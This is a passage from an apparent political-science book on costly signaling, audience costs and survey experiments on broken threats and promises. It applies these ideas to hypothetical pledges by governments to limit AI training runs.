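In Fearon's game, a defender holds a territory that a challenger wants. Each side knows how much it values the territory but can only estimate how much the other does. The defender moves first and chooses how large a signal to send, if any. The challenger sees the signal and either attacks or leaves the territory alone. If it attacks, the defender fights or gives way. The defender incurs a sunk cost when it sends the signal, whether or not the challenger attacks. It incurs an audience cost only if it gives way after an attack.

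The following figures are invented and simplify the game to two equally common types of defender.

| | Keeps the territory in peace | Fights | Gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute defender | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Reluctant defender | 8 | −4 | 0 |

Challengers also differ. They all attack if they are sure the defender will give way, but only a quarter attack if they are sure it will fight.

### The price of a sunk-cost signal

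A reluctant defender that convinced challengers it was resolute would keep its territory 75% of the time and give way otherwise, for an average payoff of 6. A resolute defender averages 16 if challengers believe it (75% of 20 plus 25% of 4) and gets 4 if they all attack, so it gains 12 from being believed. A sunk cost between 6 and 12 separates the two types. At 7, for example, the resolute defender comes out 5 ahead, while the reluctant one would lose 1 by imitating it. In general, the cost must be more than a bluffer would gain from being believed and less than the true type would gain.

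Fearon found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff by paying a sunk cost and then giving way. Defenders that signal all send the same size of signal, however finely they could adjust it. Slantchev explains in *Military Threats* that the challenger needs to know only whether the defender would fight, so a smaller signal leaves doubts and a larger one wastes money.

The game also has equilibria in which some reluctant defenders pay for the signal and bluff. Fearon rejected them because they require a challenger that sees an unexpectedly expensive signal to conclude that a reluctant defender sent it, although no reluctant defender could profit by doing so. Slantchev adds that this argument fails, and some bluffing remains, if even the most determined defender doesn't value the territory enough to pay for such a signal.

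A signal can reduce the risk of war even if its sunk cost is too small to separate the types. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, describes a state that wins 10 if its opponent yields to a demand and loses 10 if it has to back down. With no sunk cost, a weak state is willing to bluff as long as the opponent resists no more than half the time. If making the demand has a sunk cost of 7, a successful bluff gains the weak state only 3 and a failed one loses it 17, so it is willing to bluff only if the opponent resists no more than 15% of the time. In the equilibrium with bluffing, weak states bluff as often as before, but the opponent resists 15% of demands instead of 50%, and the risk of war falls in proportion.

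However, a sunk cost cannot commit the defender to fight. The money is gone whether or not it fights, so a reluctant defender that had paid would still prefer to give way when attacked.

Pure examples of sunk-cost signals are also hard to find. Slantchev suggests the American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, which were expensive to keep there and would have made little difference to an all-out nuclear war. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed scholars' usual examples and found almost no clear-cut cases. The political scientist Noam Reich goes further, arguing that determined states use neither sunk costs nor audience costs, so others come to see such efforts as a sign of hesitation.

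There may be no sunk cost that makes a promise of restraint credible, because an untrustworthy state can gain more from being trusted than a trustworthy one can, as in the stag hunt. The problem would be worst for the future dominant power that Patell and Guest consider, which might recover almost anything it had spent. A signal helps if it hurts an aggressive state more than a trustworthy one, as scrapping offensive weapons does. To back the training pledge, a government might sell the fast networking equipment that joins thousands of chips into a single training cluster. A government that only wanted to run finished models would lose much less by selling it than one planning a secret training run.

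### Two ways to tie hands

Suppose that, instead of spending money, the defender publicly vows to fight and will lose 5 if it then gives way. For a reluctant defender, fighting (−4) is now better than giving way (−5). Challengers know this, so three quarters of them stay away. Vowing is worth 5 to the reluctant defender (75% of 8 minus 25% of 4), and saying nothing is worth 0. Both types make the vow, so it binds the defender without revealing its type, as the penalty in the first chapter did.

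This case reproduces Fearon's other main results. Leaders don't bluff, because even a reluctant defender fights if challenged once its hands are tied. Averaged over the two types, the defender gets 10.5 by tying its hands, compared with 5 from the smallest sunk cost that works. But tying hands also doubles the chance of war, from 12.5% to 25%. With sunk costs, war breaks out only when a resolute defender meets a challenger that nothing can deter, whereas with tied hands the reluctant defender fights such challengers too.

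Tying hands can also work by keeping the reluctant type quiet. If a vow to fight could deter only a quarter of challengers, a reluctant defender that made it would have to fight three times out of four and would lose 1 on average. It therefore says nothing, while a resolute defender still gains by speaking. The vow now reveals the defender's type, as a sunk cost would, but nobody ever incurs the penalty. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reads Fearon's distinction as one between commitment, which comes from tying hands, and signaling, which comes from sinking costs. The contrast is useful, but tying hands can serve as a commitment or a signal, depending on how tempting the vow is to a reluctant defender.

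The same is true of promises. In the version of the training pledge in which a lead is valuable, each state gets 7 if both hold back and 6 if both train, while a state that trains alone gets 8. If breaking the pledge carries a penalty of 2, cheating is worth only 6, so a state that pledges will keep its word. A second state might be so confident of winning that an open race is worth 7.5 to it and cheating is worth 9. The penalty cuts the value of cheating to 7, the same as keeping its word, so it prefers the open race and makes no pledge. The penalty therefore holds the first state to its pledge, and the second state's refusal to pledge reveals its confidence. With a penalty of only 0.5, both states would pledge and then cheat.

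Fearon warns that a leader who has vowed to fight may end up in a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. A leader who has vowed restraint may instead keep holding back after the rival has cheated. In the training example, the first state gets 5 if it keeps its word while its rival trains, and 4 (6 minus the penalty of 2) if it trains too, so it holds back and falls behind. A pledge that lapses if the other side breaks its own would avoid this, provided the audience accepts that the other side cheated.

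### Mobilization and the return of bluffing

Fearon treated the two signals separately, but mobilizing an army involves both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization makes the state more likely to win. This makes fighting more attractive to the state, which ties its hands, and less attractive to its opponent, an effect that neither of Fearon's signals has.

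Bluffing returns in this model. In one of Slantchev's examples, rescaled here, a state holds territory that is worth 60 to it. Its rival values the territory at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the rival knows which. Apart from what they spend on troops, war costs the holder 20 and the rival 35. The holder does best by spending 7 on its forces. Any rival that values the territory at more than 33 then spends 33, and the holder gives it up without a fight. Rivals that value it at between 33 and 42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the holder resisted. They make up 13% of the rivals that mobilize. The holder does not resist because 87% of the time it would have to fight a force nearly five times the size of its own, with less than one chance in five of winning.

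In Fearon's model of tied hands, a determined state can separate itself from bluffers by raising its stake, because it never has to forfeit it. A mobilizing state pays for every soldier, so it stops at a level that some bluffers can also afford. The holder could have kept bluffers out by spending about 28 at the start, but that would have cost it more than the bluffers did.

Bluffing disappears when the rival loses little by fighting. If it loses only 1, the holder spends 25 and war breaks out 19% of the time. The most dangerous rivals value the territory moderately, at between 36 and 55. They care enough to fight but not enough to spend the 50 that would make the holder give up. A rival that cares more spends the 50 and gets the territory, so the largest mobilizations in this example end without war.

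The counterpart for a promise is partial disarmament, which costs something now and reduces what a state could gain by breaking its word. By Slantchev's logic, a restrained government would give up only as much as it needed to, and some aggressive governments might give up the same amount. A government could close one large data center to win its rival's trust and keep enough chips elsewhere for the training run it had promised not to make. The rival might reasonably accept this, because even an insincere closure would weaken the government that made it.

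### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two signals differ in two respects at once. A state pays a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, and an audience cost later, only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separates timing from conditions and arrives at four kinds of cost. A government making the training pledge could use any of them:

- **Sunk costs** are paid now and never recovered. The government compensates its companies for canceling planned training runs.
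- **Tied-hands costs** are paid later, and only after a breach. The government agrees to pay its rival a fixed sum if it exceeds the limit.
- **Installment costs** are paid later, whatever happens. The government undertakes to fund an international inspection office for ten years.
- **Reducible costs** are paid now, but the state can offset them by keeping its word. The government leaves a deposit with a neutral bank, which returns it if the pledge expires unbroken.

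Quek compares a reducible cost to packing a suitcase before threatening to move out, since anyone who moves out has to pack anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, which would not have helped win a war but would have made one less costly. A government can stop paying installment costs, so a promise to fund inspectors for ten years may need a penalty behind it.

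In December 2017, Quek tested the four kinds by having 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war over territory. The signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
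| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A large sunk or tied-hands cost made the threat more believable, but a small one did not. For installment costs, even the difference between costs of 0 and 10 was too small to rule out chance. Only reducible costs helped at both levels, and Quek suggests that people may find it natural for a country to want its money back.

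The results for costless threats are a reason for some caution. When the cost is 0, all four descriptions amount to the same thing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider spread than most of the effects in the table. The tied-hands and reducible versions are also equivalent in money terms, because in both a country that follows through ends up paying nothing and one that doesn't loses the full amount. Respondents rated these two versions almost equally at costs of 2 and 10. The apparent advantage of reducible costs comes largely from the low rating of the costless version, which may be due to its wording. The experiment also tested only threats.

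The main advantage of a deposit may be one the experiment doesn't capture. A neutral bank already holds the money, whereas an audience cost depends on somebody being willing to impose it years later.

### Choosing the signal in advance

Tying hands works in Fearon's game because leaders can create penalties as large as they need. There is little evidence that real audience costs are that large, and small ones can do harm. If the defender in the first example could create a penalty of only 1 for breaking its vow, a reluctant defender would make the vow and then give way if challenged. Challengers would therefore see an even chance that any vow was a bluff, and only about 19% of them would stay away, the same share as without a vow. The vow's only effect would be to penalize bluffers who were challenged.

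Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule for how it will signal once it knows. The rule might require it to hold a small, visible exercise if it is resolute and to do nothing if it is reluctant. The state can still fight or back down, and gives up only its control over what it reveals.

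Without such a rule, a signal has to be costly because only its cost keeps a reluctant state from copying it. With the rule, a reluctant state cannot copy the signal however little it costs, so challengers only need to be able to distinguish it from inaction. The state should therefore choose the least costly action that others will notice. The table compares the methods for the same defender and challengers, with an exercise that costs 0.2.

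| Method | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 4.3 | 41% |
| Vow with a penalty of 1 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Sunk cost of just over 6 | 5.0 | 12.5% |
| Rule set in advance, exercise costing 0.2 | 7.9 | 12.5% |
| Vow with a penalty of 5 | 10.5 | 25% |

A large enough audience cost still gives the defender the best result. When it isn't available, the rule does better than a weak vow and leads to fewer wars. The signal's meaning can also reverse. If most defenders are resolute, having the rare reluctant one hold the exercise uses fewer resources, so not holding it shows resolve.

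Sawada and colleagues suggest two ways to make a state follow its rule. The first is law, which could build on existing plans such as the American DEFCON system, which ties levels of military readiness to specified measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would notice at once if the United States relaxed its alert, although maintaining it was wearing out large amounts of spare parts. The second is an automated system that assesses the situation and issues the signal itself. Such a system need not have any role in decisions to use weapons, so it could coexist with a pledge like the one made in Lima.

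A similar rule could support a promise of restraint. A country might pass a law requiring an independent agency to publish a notice whenever the government authorizes a training run above the limit. In most years the absence of a notice would be reassuring, at almost no cost. But an aggressive government would have a strong motive to suppress the notice, and Sawada and colleagues leave the case in which a state can change its rule after the fact for later research. The state must also adopt the rule before it knows its own type. A government already planning to race would not propose such a law, though a legislature that did not know who would be in power ten years later might.

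The theory limits the value of promises in another way. In the model, setting a rule in advance helps a state whether or not its rivals trust it, provided that challengers differ enough in how much they want the prize. But the worried rival in the first chapter had a single tipping point, and attacked unless it was at least 60% sure of restraint. If that rival puts the chance that a country's next government will be restrained at 50%, it will attack whoever takes office, and a notice law would let it spare a restrained government. If it starts at 67%, it will wait in any case, and the law could only expose an aggressive government to attack. Countries that their rivals distrust therefore have the most to gain from such a law, while a country that its rivals already trust may prefer to leave them uncertain.

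## Domestic audience costs: the theory and the evidence from threats

The vows in the last chapter helped the defender only if the penalty for breaking them was large enough. Most theories assume that a leader's own public imposes this penalty, which is called the *domestic audience cost*. Most of the evidence about it concerns leaders who threaten force and then back down.

### Fearon's argument

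The modern theory begins with Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He models a crisis as a public contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost that grows as the confrontation goes on.

Suppose war would leave a leader worse off than a quiet retreat by anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and only the leader knows the figure. Backing down carries no penalty at first, so no leader would rather fight, but the public adds a penalty of 1 for each week of confrontation. After four weeks, the 40 leaders in 100 who would lose less than 4 by fighting prefer war to retreat. Some of the other 60 will have given up earlier, when the penalty was smaller. If half of them have, 70 leaders are still in the crisis, and 40 of those (57%) would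 rather fight than back down. A rival therefore has good reason to take the threat more seriously each week, even if no fighting has begun.

If the rival's public added a penalty of 0.5 a week, only 20 of 100 rival leaders would prefer war to retreat after four weeks. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. In his model, publicly known military strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account before they entered. He expected democracies to have stronger audiences, and so to signal their intentions more clearly. He also suggested that this might ease the fear between democracies that drives arms races. But easing that fear would require a democracy to convince others that it is peaceful, and the model includes threats but no promises.

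One of Fearon's motivating examples was President Kennedy's televised speech in October 1962 announcing a naval blockade of Cuba. For the speech to work as the theory requires, Americans had to notice Kennedy's demand and be ready to punish him for dropping it. The punishment had to matter to him even against the risk of nuclear war. Khrushchev also had to understand all of this. Critics have found reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

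### Why voters would punish a sensible retreat

Fearon's model assumes that voters punish a leader who threatens war and then backs down, but it doesn't explain why they would. If the rival stands firm and war would now be a disaster, a voter who cares about the country should be glad that the leader backed down. Later theorists have tried to explain why voters would punish the leader anyway.

Alastair Smith's answer, in "International Crises and Domestic Politics" (1998), is that voters can infer something about a leader's competence from a retreat. Imagine 100 leaders whose threats have failed to move a rival, half of them competent. Competent leaders are better at managing a war, so 90% of them follow through, compared with 30% of the others. Of the 40 who back down, only 5 are competent. A voter who knows this will prefer almost any replacement, since a new leader has an even chance of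 being competent and the current one has a one-in-eight chance. The voter may believe that this particular retreat was wise and still want the leader gone. On this account, a retreat that competent leaders would also have made should carry little or no penalty.

In the model in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006), citizens want to punish leaders for policies they would have rejected if they had known as much as the government did. But a leader will call any retreat prudent, and an opposition that wants power may call any retreat a disgrace. Voters learn little from either statement, for the same reason that a rival learns nothing from a pledge every government makes. They can learn more from the press, even though its reports are noisy and may be biased, so the audience cost depends heavily on whether journalists can report freely.

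Scott Ashworth and Kristopher Ramsay, in "Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises" (2024), ask what penalties voters would choose if they could set them before a crisis. The example of the defender in the last chapter shows why voters might want either a large penalty or none. But once the leader has backed down, punishing him does nothing to improve the outcome of that crisis, so voters may be tempted to forgive him unless they have some further reason to punish. Smith's argument about competence gives them one, and so does Guisinger and Smith's argument that removing a leader caught bluffing restores the country's credibility.

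### Why researchers turned to experiments

Audience costs are hard to measure by looking at what happened to leaders who backed down, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty try to avoid that position. Suppose that half of the leaders tempted to bluff would lose 25 points of approval if they retreated, and half would lose 5. If only the second group bluffs, a historian will find penalties of 5 points, although the average penalty these leaders faced was 15. Kenneth Schultz pointed out in "Looking for Audience Costs" (2001) that the strongest audience costs are therefore the least likely to appear in the record. As with reputation, the record also leaves out crises that never began, in this case because the rival conceded early.

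In "Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations" (2007), Michael Tomz tested for audience costs by presenting 1,127 American adults with a hypothetical crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back but sent no troops when the invasion continued. The outcome was the same in both versions, so the threat was the only difference. About a third of the first group disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with about half of the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the invader's strength, its motives and the American interests at stake, and found a penalty for backing down across a wide range of conditions. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating, and larger among politically active people. Preliminary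 evidence suggested that respondents were mainly worried about the reputation of the country or its leader.

The effect also appears outside the United States. Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, found it in a survey of 2,235 people in Britain, though its size varied.

It is less clear what the respondents were punishing. One of Tomz's two presidents stayed out of the conflict, while the other threatened war and then backed down, and some people dislike such threats whatever happens next. Suppose that 60% approve of a president who stays out, 50% of one who makes a threat, and 40% of one who makes a threat and then retreats. An experiment that compares only the first and last figures would find an audience cost of 20 points, but half of it would be a penalty for making the threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the two penalties experimentally in *Decomposing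 Audience Costs* and concluded that earlier studies may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. The mix also depends on the leader's supporters, since doves mostly object to the threat and hawks to the retreat.

A penalty for belligerence falls on the leader as soon as he makes a threat, whether or not he carries it out, so it works like a sunk cost and does not tie his hands. A leader whose supporters are mostly doves may therefore lose support by making a public threat and still be free to back down. A promise of restraint is not a threat, so only the penalty for inconsistency could apply to it.

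Another doubt is whether partisan voters still punish their own side. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (*Is There a Trump Effect?*) asked Americans during the 2016 presidential transition about an empty threat by Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, and the public treated him no differently from the others. But both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by explaining that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this explanation from him. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president could also reduce the penalty by citing new information.

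Excuses make it hard to rely on audience costs. In the first chapter's example of a binding pledge, an excuse that removed just over a sixth of the penalty would make cheating worthwhile. Almost any president can say that a decision serves America's interest, so a rival should discount the penalty in advance. But respondents in an experiment hear the excuse unchallenged, whereas a real opposition would dispute it, and the retreating president could not count on the same sympathy.

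### Whether the rival notices

A penalty for backing down works as a signal only if the other side knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed Tomz's design and asked 1,404 Americans to imagine themselves as the target. A foreign leader either did or did not threaten to remove an American military base from a neighboring country by force, and in the end took no action. Respondents expected the leader's approval among his own people to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than when there was no threat. Before learning the outcome, those who had read about a threat were over 20 points more likely to expect an attack. The results were about the same whether the leader was elected or a dictator, which bears on whether autocrats can tie their hands.

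Khrushchev seems to have been less attentive than these respondents. Takei and colleagues recount historical work on the missile crisis suggesting that he gave little weight to American domestic politics, or behaved as though he did not understand the position Kennedy had put himself in. A survey that describes a foreign leader's threat and then asks about public approval draws attention to the connection between the two, which a foreign government might overlook. The experiment shows that people can follow the reasoning when someone sets it out for them, but not that they would think of it during a crisis, with many other things to consider.

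### The historical case against

In "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons. Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously, so their threats leave them a way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said before. Voters care about national honor, but they would resent a humiliation whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian targets do not see democratic politics as the theory requires.

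In the few cases where Snyder and Borghard saw domestic costs at work, the public was already hawkish before the leader made a threat. A leader who then stood firm may have feared being caught in a bluff, or may only have feared defying voters who wanted a fight. Telling these motives apart would require a case in which the public opposed military action but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat of it. None of their cases fits that description well.

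The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises in "Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis" (2012) and also found little sign of the mechanism. The crises included Fashoda in 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over a fort on the upper Nile, and Agadir in 1911, which began when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco.

Other critics question whether democracies make more credible threats. Several statistical studies from around 2000 found that democracies were less likely to back down in a crisis and less likely to meet resistance when they started one. In "The Illusion of Democratic Credibility" (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that the standard datasets included many disputes in which no leader had threatened anyone. They assembled a dataset of actual military threats and found no relationship between a government's type and the success of its threats.

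Gartzke and Lupu replied to the historians in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), although they said that they too were ambivalent about the theory. Their main point is that the theory describes a mechanism, a particular way in which a threat becomes believable. Statistics on crises can show whether democracies make more effective threats without showing why, just as a drug trial can show that a medicine works without showing how. If democracies do make more effective threats, there could be many other reasons. If they don't, Fearon may have been wrong only about democracies, because autocrats may be able to create audience costs too. So Downes and Sechser's result damages one prediction of the theory more than the theory itself.

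Gartzke and Lupu think that archives are no better at revealing the mechanism. A leader who planned to use public opinion to tie his own hands would have good reason not to write this down, since voters who learned of the plan might refuse to punish him for backing down. He might not even have thought about it consciously. Slantchev's *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) was harsher about Trachtenberg's article, arguing that it ignored most of the theory's development since 1994 and that the evidence in many of the cases was unpersuasive.

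This defense makes the theory hard to test, and Gartzke and Lupu concede in a footnote that critics can fairly count such difficulty as evidence against a theory. If leaders conceal the mechanism whenever they use it and avoid threats whenever it is strong, it is hard to say what historical record would count against the theory.

Some leaders may not foresee the penalty. In July 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark's rights would have to contend with more than Denmark. Prussia and Austria invaded early the next year, Britain stayed out, and Palmerston's government survived a censure vote in the House of Commons by only 18 votes. Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy, who studied this crisis in "Politics, audience costs, and signalling" (2021), suggest that leaders may be unaware of audience costs and that governments may have had to learn to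 use them to send signals. That would help explain why the older crises in Trachtenberg's sample show so little trace of such signalling.

### How much the missing evidence should count

Two 2026 reviews return to this dispute. Hiroyuki Hoshiro's "Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory" takes up the distinction between correlations and mechanisms that Gartzke and Lupu insisted on. Shiping Tang's "The Empirical Evidence of Audience Costs Theory" applies Bayesian logic to the accumulated case studies. The same logic can help historians decide what to infer when they find no evidence of audience costs.

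Suppose a reader thinks the theory is 50% likely to be true, then learns that a search of twelve crises found no document showing that audience costs mattered. The more often such a document would survive if the theory were true, the more the reader's confidence should fall. The figures below are invented and assume that no misleading documents turn up if the theory is false.

| If the theory is true, audience costs matter in | and leave a document | Chance of finding nothing in 12 crises | Belief in the theory afterwards |
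|---|---|---|---|
| Every crisis | 1 time in 5 | 7% | 6% |
| Every crisis | 1 time in 20 | 54% | 35% |
| 1 crisis in 10 | 1 time in 5 | 78% | 44% |

The historians' conclusion resembles the top row. Gartzke and Lupu's point about secrecy supports the middle row, and Schultz's point about selection gives some support to the bottom one. But the bottom row is little reassurance to a government that wants to use audience costs, because it preserves the theory by supposing that they rarely matter in the crises that actually occur. This could be because audience costs are strong enough to prevent crises or because they are usually too weak to notice, and archival evidence isn't enough to tell which.

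Statistical tests can try to get around the problem by looking for less direct effects. Suzuki (2018), in *Audience costs, domestic economy and coercive diplomacy*, reasoned that a foreign failure does the most harm to a leader whose economy is already weak, so that leader's threats should be more credible. He found no support for this. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, instead estimated the size of the penalty for backing down from a model of repeated crises, because simple correlations can mislead. A government may accept a larger penalty if it expects the peace to last than if it expects to face the same rival again next year.

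Sawada and colleagues, who cite both 2026 reviews, find a good deal of evidence consistent with audience costs, but much less that they are typically large enough to commit a leader. Tomz's experiment can't settle whether they are, because it compares a president who bluffs with one who never made a threat. It shows that bluffing is unpopular, but not that a leader would rather fight than retreat. A president facing a 16-point rise in disapproval may reasonably expect an unpopular war to be worse.

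The critics' points also apply to the Lima statement. Its reference to a "need" for human control is wording that Snyder and Borghard would expect from leaders who want to keep some flexibility. If a later president did let a machine decide on the use of nuclear weapons, most voters would presumably be appalled whether or not Biden had said anything in Lima. The prospect of their anger would help restrain that president, but the audience cost of the pledge is only the extra anger that breaking it would cause.

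## Whether publics punish leaders for breaking promises of restraint

A leader who threatens war and then retreats gives voters two reasons to disapprove: he broke his word, and he looks weak. A leader who breaks a promise of restraint has also broken his word, but many voters will think he looks strong. If he keeps the promise while a rival takes advantage of it, he may look weak. The experiments in the last chapter can't show how voters weigh keeping one's word against looking strong, because every inconsistent leader in them backed down.

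American presidents have broken promises of restraint. Abraham Lincoln said in his March 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. In late April, after the Confederates had bombarded Fort Sumter, he still denied that he intended to invade Virginia, and in July his army lost a battle there. Woodrow Wilson won re-election in 1916 as the man who had kept the country out of the First World War, and took it into the war the following April. Both could point to something the enemy had done since the promise.

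### Backing out and backing in

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, noted that scholars had studied broken threats at length but had hardly studied broken promises. If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish leaders for breaking either. To test this, they surveyed 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Everyone read that one country had invaded its neighbor. The president either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president then either sent troops or did not. Some of the presidents who changed course cited new information. These variations made six groups of about 370 people each.

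| What the president said | What the president then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops ("backing in") | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US would send troops | Sent none ("backing out") | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |

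Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action and differed only in what they had said beforehand. Among those who sent no troops, the one who had threatened to send them was 22 points less popular. Among those who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out was 12 points less popular. Voters punished the broken promise about half as much as the broken threat, and the difference was statistically significant.

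The 12-point figure comes from a comparison with a president who threatened to send troops and then did. None of the six presidents sent troops without saying anything beforehand. If some respondents dislike threats, a silent president would have scored higher than 53%, and the true penalty for the broken promise is larger than 12 points. If they like a president to give fair warning, the true penalty is smaller.

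The new information combined intelligence suggesting that the other course was in America's interest with agreement from military experts. With this excuse, the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out shrank from 12 points to 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The excuse helped a president who backed down from a threat even more, making him 14 points more popular than one who had promised to stay out and done so. But a weaker excuse is enough to offset the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, because that penalty is smaller to begin with than the penalty for backing down from a threat.

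The reason for the smaller penalty is less clear. When the president gave no reason for changing course, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume there was new information if the president had gone to war than if the president had backed down. Many people apparently supply the excuse themselves. The wording may also have mattered. The threat named the event that would trigger it, whereas "would stay out" had no conditions or time limit, and Levy and colleagues suspect that people heard it as "would stay out at this time". They suggest testing promises of different strength, up to "under no circumstances will we ever intervene". If they are right, publics should punish leaders more for breaking a pledge that says exactly what a government will not do, and for how long. The penalty for breaking the vaguely worded Lima statement would be among the smallest.

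Respondents also answered questions about why they disapproved. Backing out of a threat made them over 30 points more likely to call the president incompetent, but breaking a promise to stay out added only 8. Yet both made them over 30 points more likely to doubt that other countries would believe American threats and promises. So respondents saw that breaking the promise would damage their country's credibility, but mostly didn't blame the president for it. Few people think a president incompetent for going to war after an enemy has pressed on with an invasion. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes similar findings from a political scientist's research with Nicholas Sambanis, in which voters cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how well he managed the nation's reputation.

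### A replication without the penalty

Another team repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that Americans again punished a president who backed out of a threat. But a president who went to war after promising to stay out got no less support than one who had been consistent.

Chance could explain some of the difference. The original estimate was 12 points, with a margin of error from 4 to 19. A repeat with groups of the same size would detect a true penalty of 12 points about nine times in ten, but would miss one of 6 points more than half the time. Both results are therefore compatible with a small but real penalty.

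*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* suggests instead that scholars may have overstated the importance of consistency, or that the penalty depends on the time and context. The second explanation is plausible for such a loosely worded promise, because respondents have to decide how long it was meant to last, and the news may influence their answer. During the 2014 survey, Barack Obama ordered air strikes in Iraq less than three years after the last American troops had left. The 2021 survey coincided with the withdrawal from Afghanistan. It is hard to say which event would make people care more whether a leader keeps a promise to stay out of a war.

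Kai Quek used a similar design in "Type II Audience Costs" (2017) and found that people do punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. Since two results point one way and one points the other, the penalty most likely exists but is small, and a rival would probably be unwise to rely on it.

### When voters want what the broken promise brings

The president in these experiments made a promise about a war between other countries, and made it to Americans at least as much as to the invader. A restraint pledge is made to another government, and breaking it may give voters something they want. Trade agreements are a closer parallel in this respect, because a government that breaks one usually does so to benefit its own people.

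In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) had about 3,500 Americans read about a fictional company losing customers to a cheaper European competitor. In the story, the president restricted imports to protect the company's workers. Some respondents also read the objection that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Respondents later answered a question about whether the government should encourage or discourage trade.

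| View of trade | Approval with no objection | Approval after reading of the broken agreement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |
| All respondents | 68.8% | 58.0% | −10.8 |

(Not everyone answered the trade question, so the first three rows don't average out to the last.)

Chaudoin concludes that a broken trade agreement matters mainly to people with no view on the policy, because supporters of free trade already disliked the restrictions and opponents liked them too much to care. The evidence for this contrast is thin. The 14-point drop in approval among people with no view just misses statistical significance, and the drops in the three groups are too imprecise to show that they differ. Some of the 14 points may also have nothing to do with the broken promise, since a vague objection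 that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences" lowered approval in the same group by 7.6 points.

A follow-up survey also supports the conclusion. Half of the respondents answered leading questions that linked trade with unemployment before they read about the brackets. Among them, learning of the broken agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 among the other half. If voters cared about consistency for its own sake, a few questions about jobs would not have changed their reaction so much.

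Another follow-up, with about 500 people, tested three objections to the breach: that America would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, and that a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the first effect could have been due to chance. The other two objections are less relevant to a restraint pledge. No treaty backs such a pledge, so no court could rule on a breach. Retaliation may well frighten voters, but a rival can retaliate against an AI buildup whether or not anyone promised not to begin one.

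Chaudoin adds that voters can more easily judge whether a leader kept a promise about war than one about economic cooperation. Voters can easily tell whether troops have landed. A limit on the computing power used in a training run is much more like a trade rule, because most voters would need somebody to tell them that the government had exceeded it.

Foreign publics may judge a breach more severely. In a May 2024 survey experiment mentioned in an earlier chapter, 1,515 American adults read a scenario set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Half were told only about the buildup, and the other half were also told that it departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Since the buildup was the same, any difference between the groups' responses came from the broken commitment.

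Respondents rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments on a scale from 1 to 4. The reminder of the old promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 and Japan's by 0.16. The share likely to believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan could be chance. The reminder did not measurably change respondents' willingness to work with either government.

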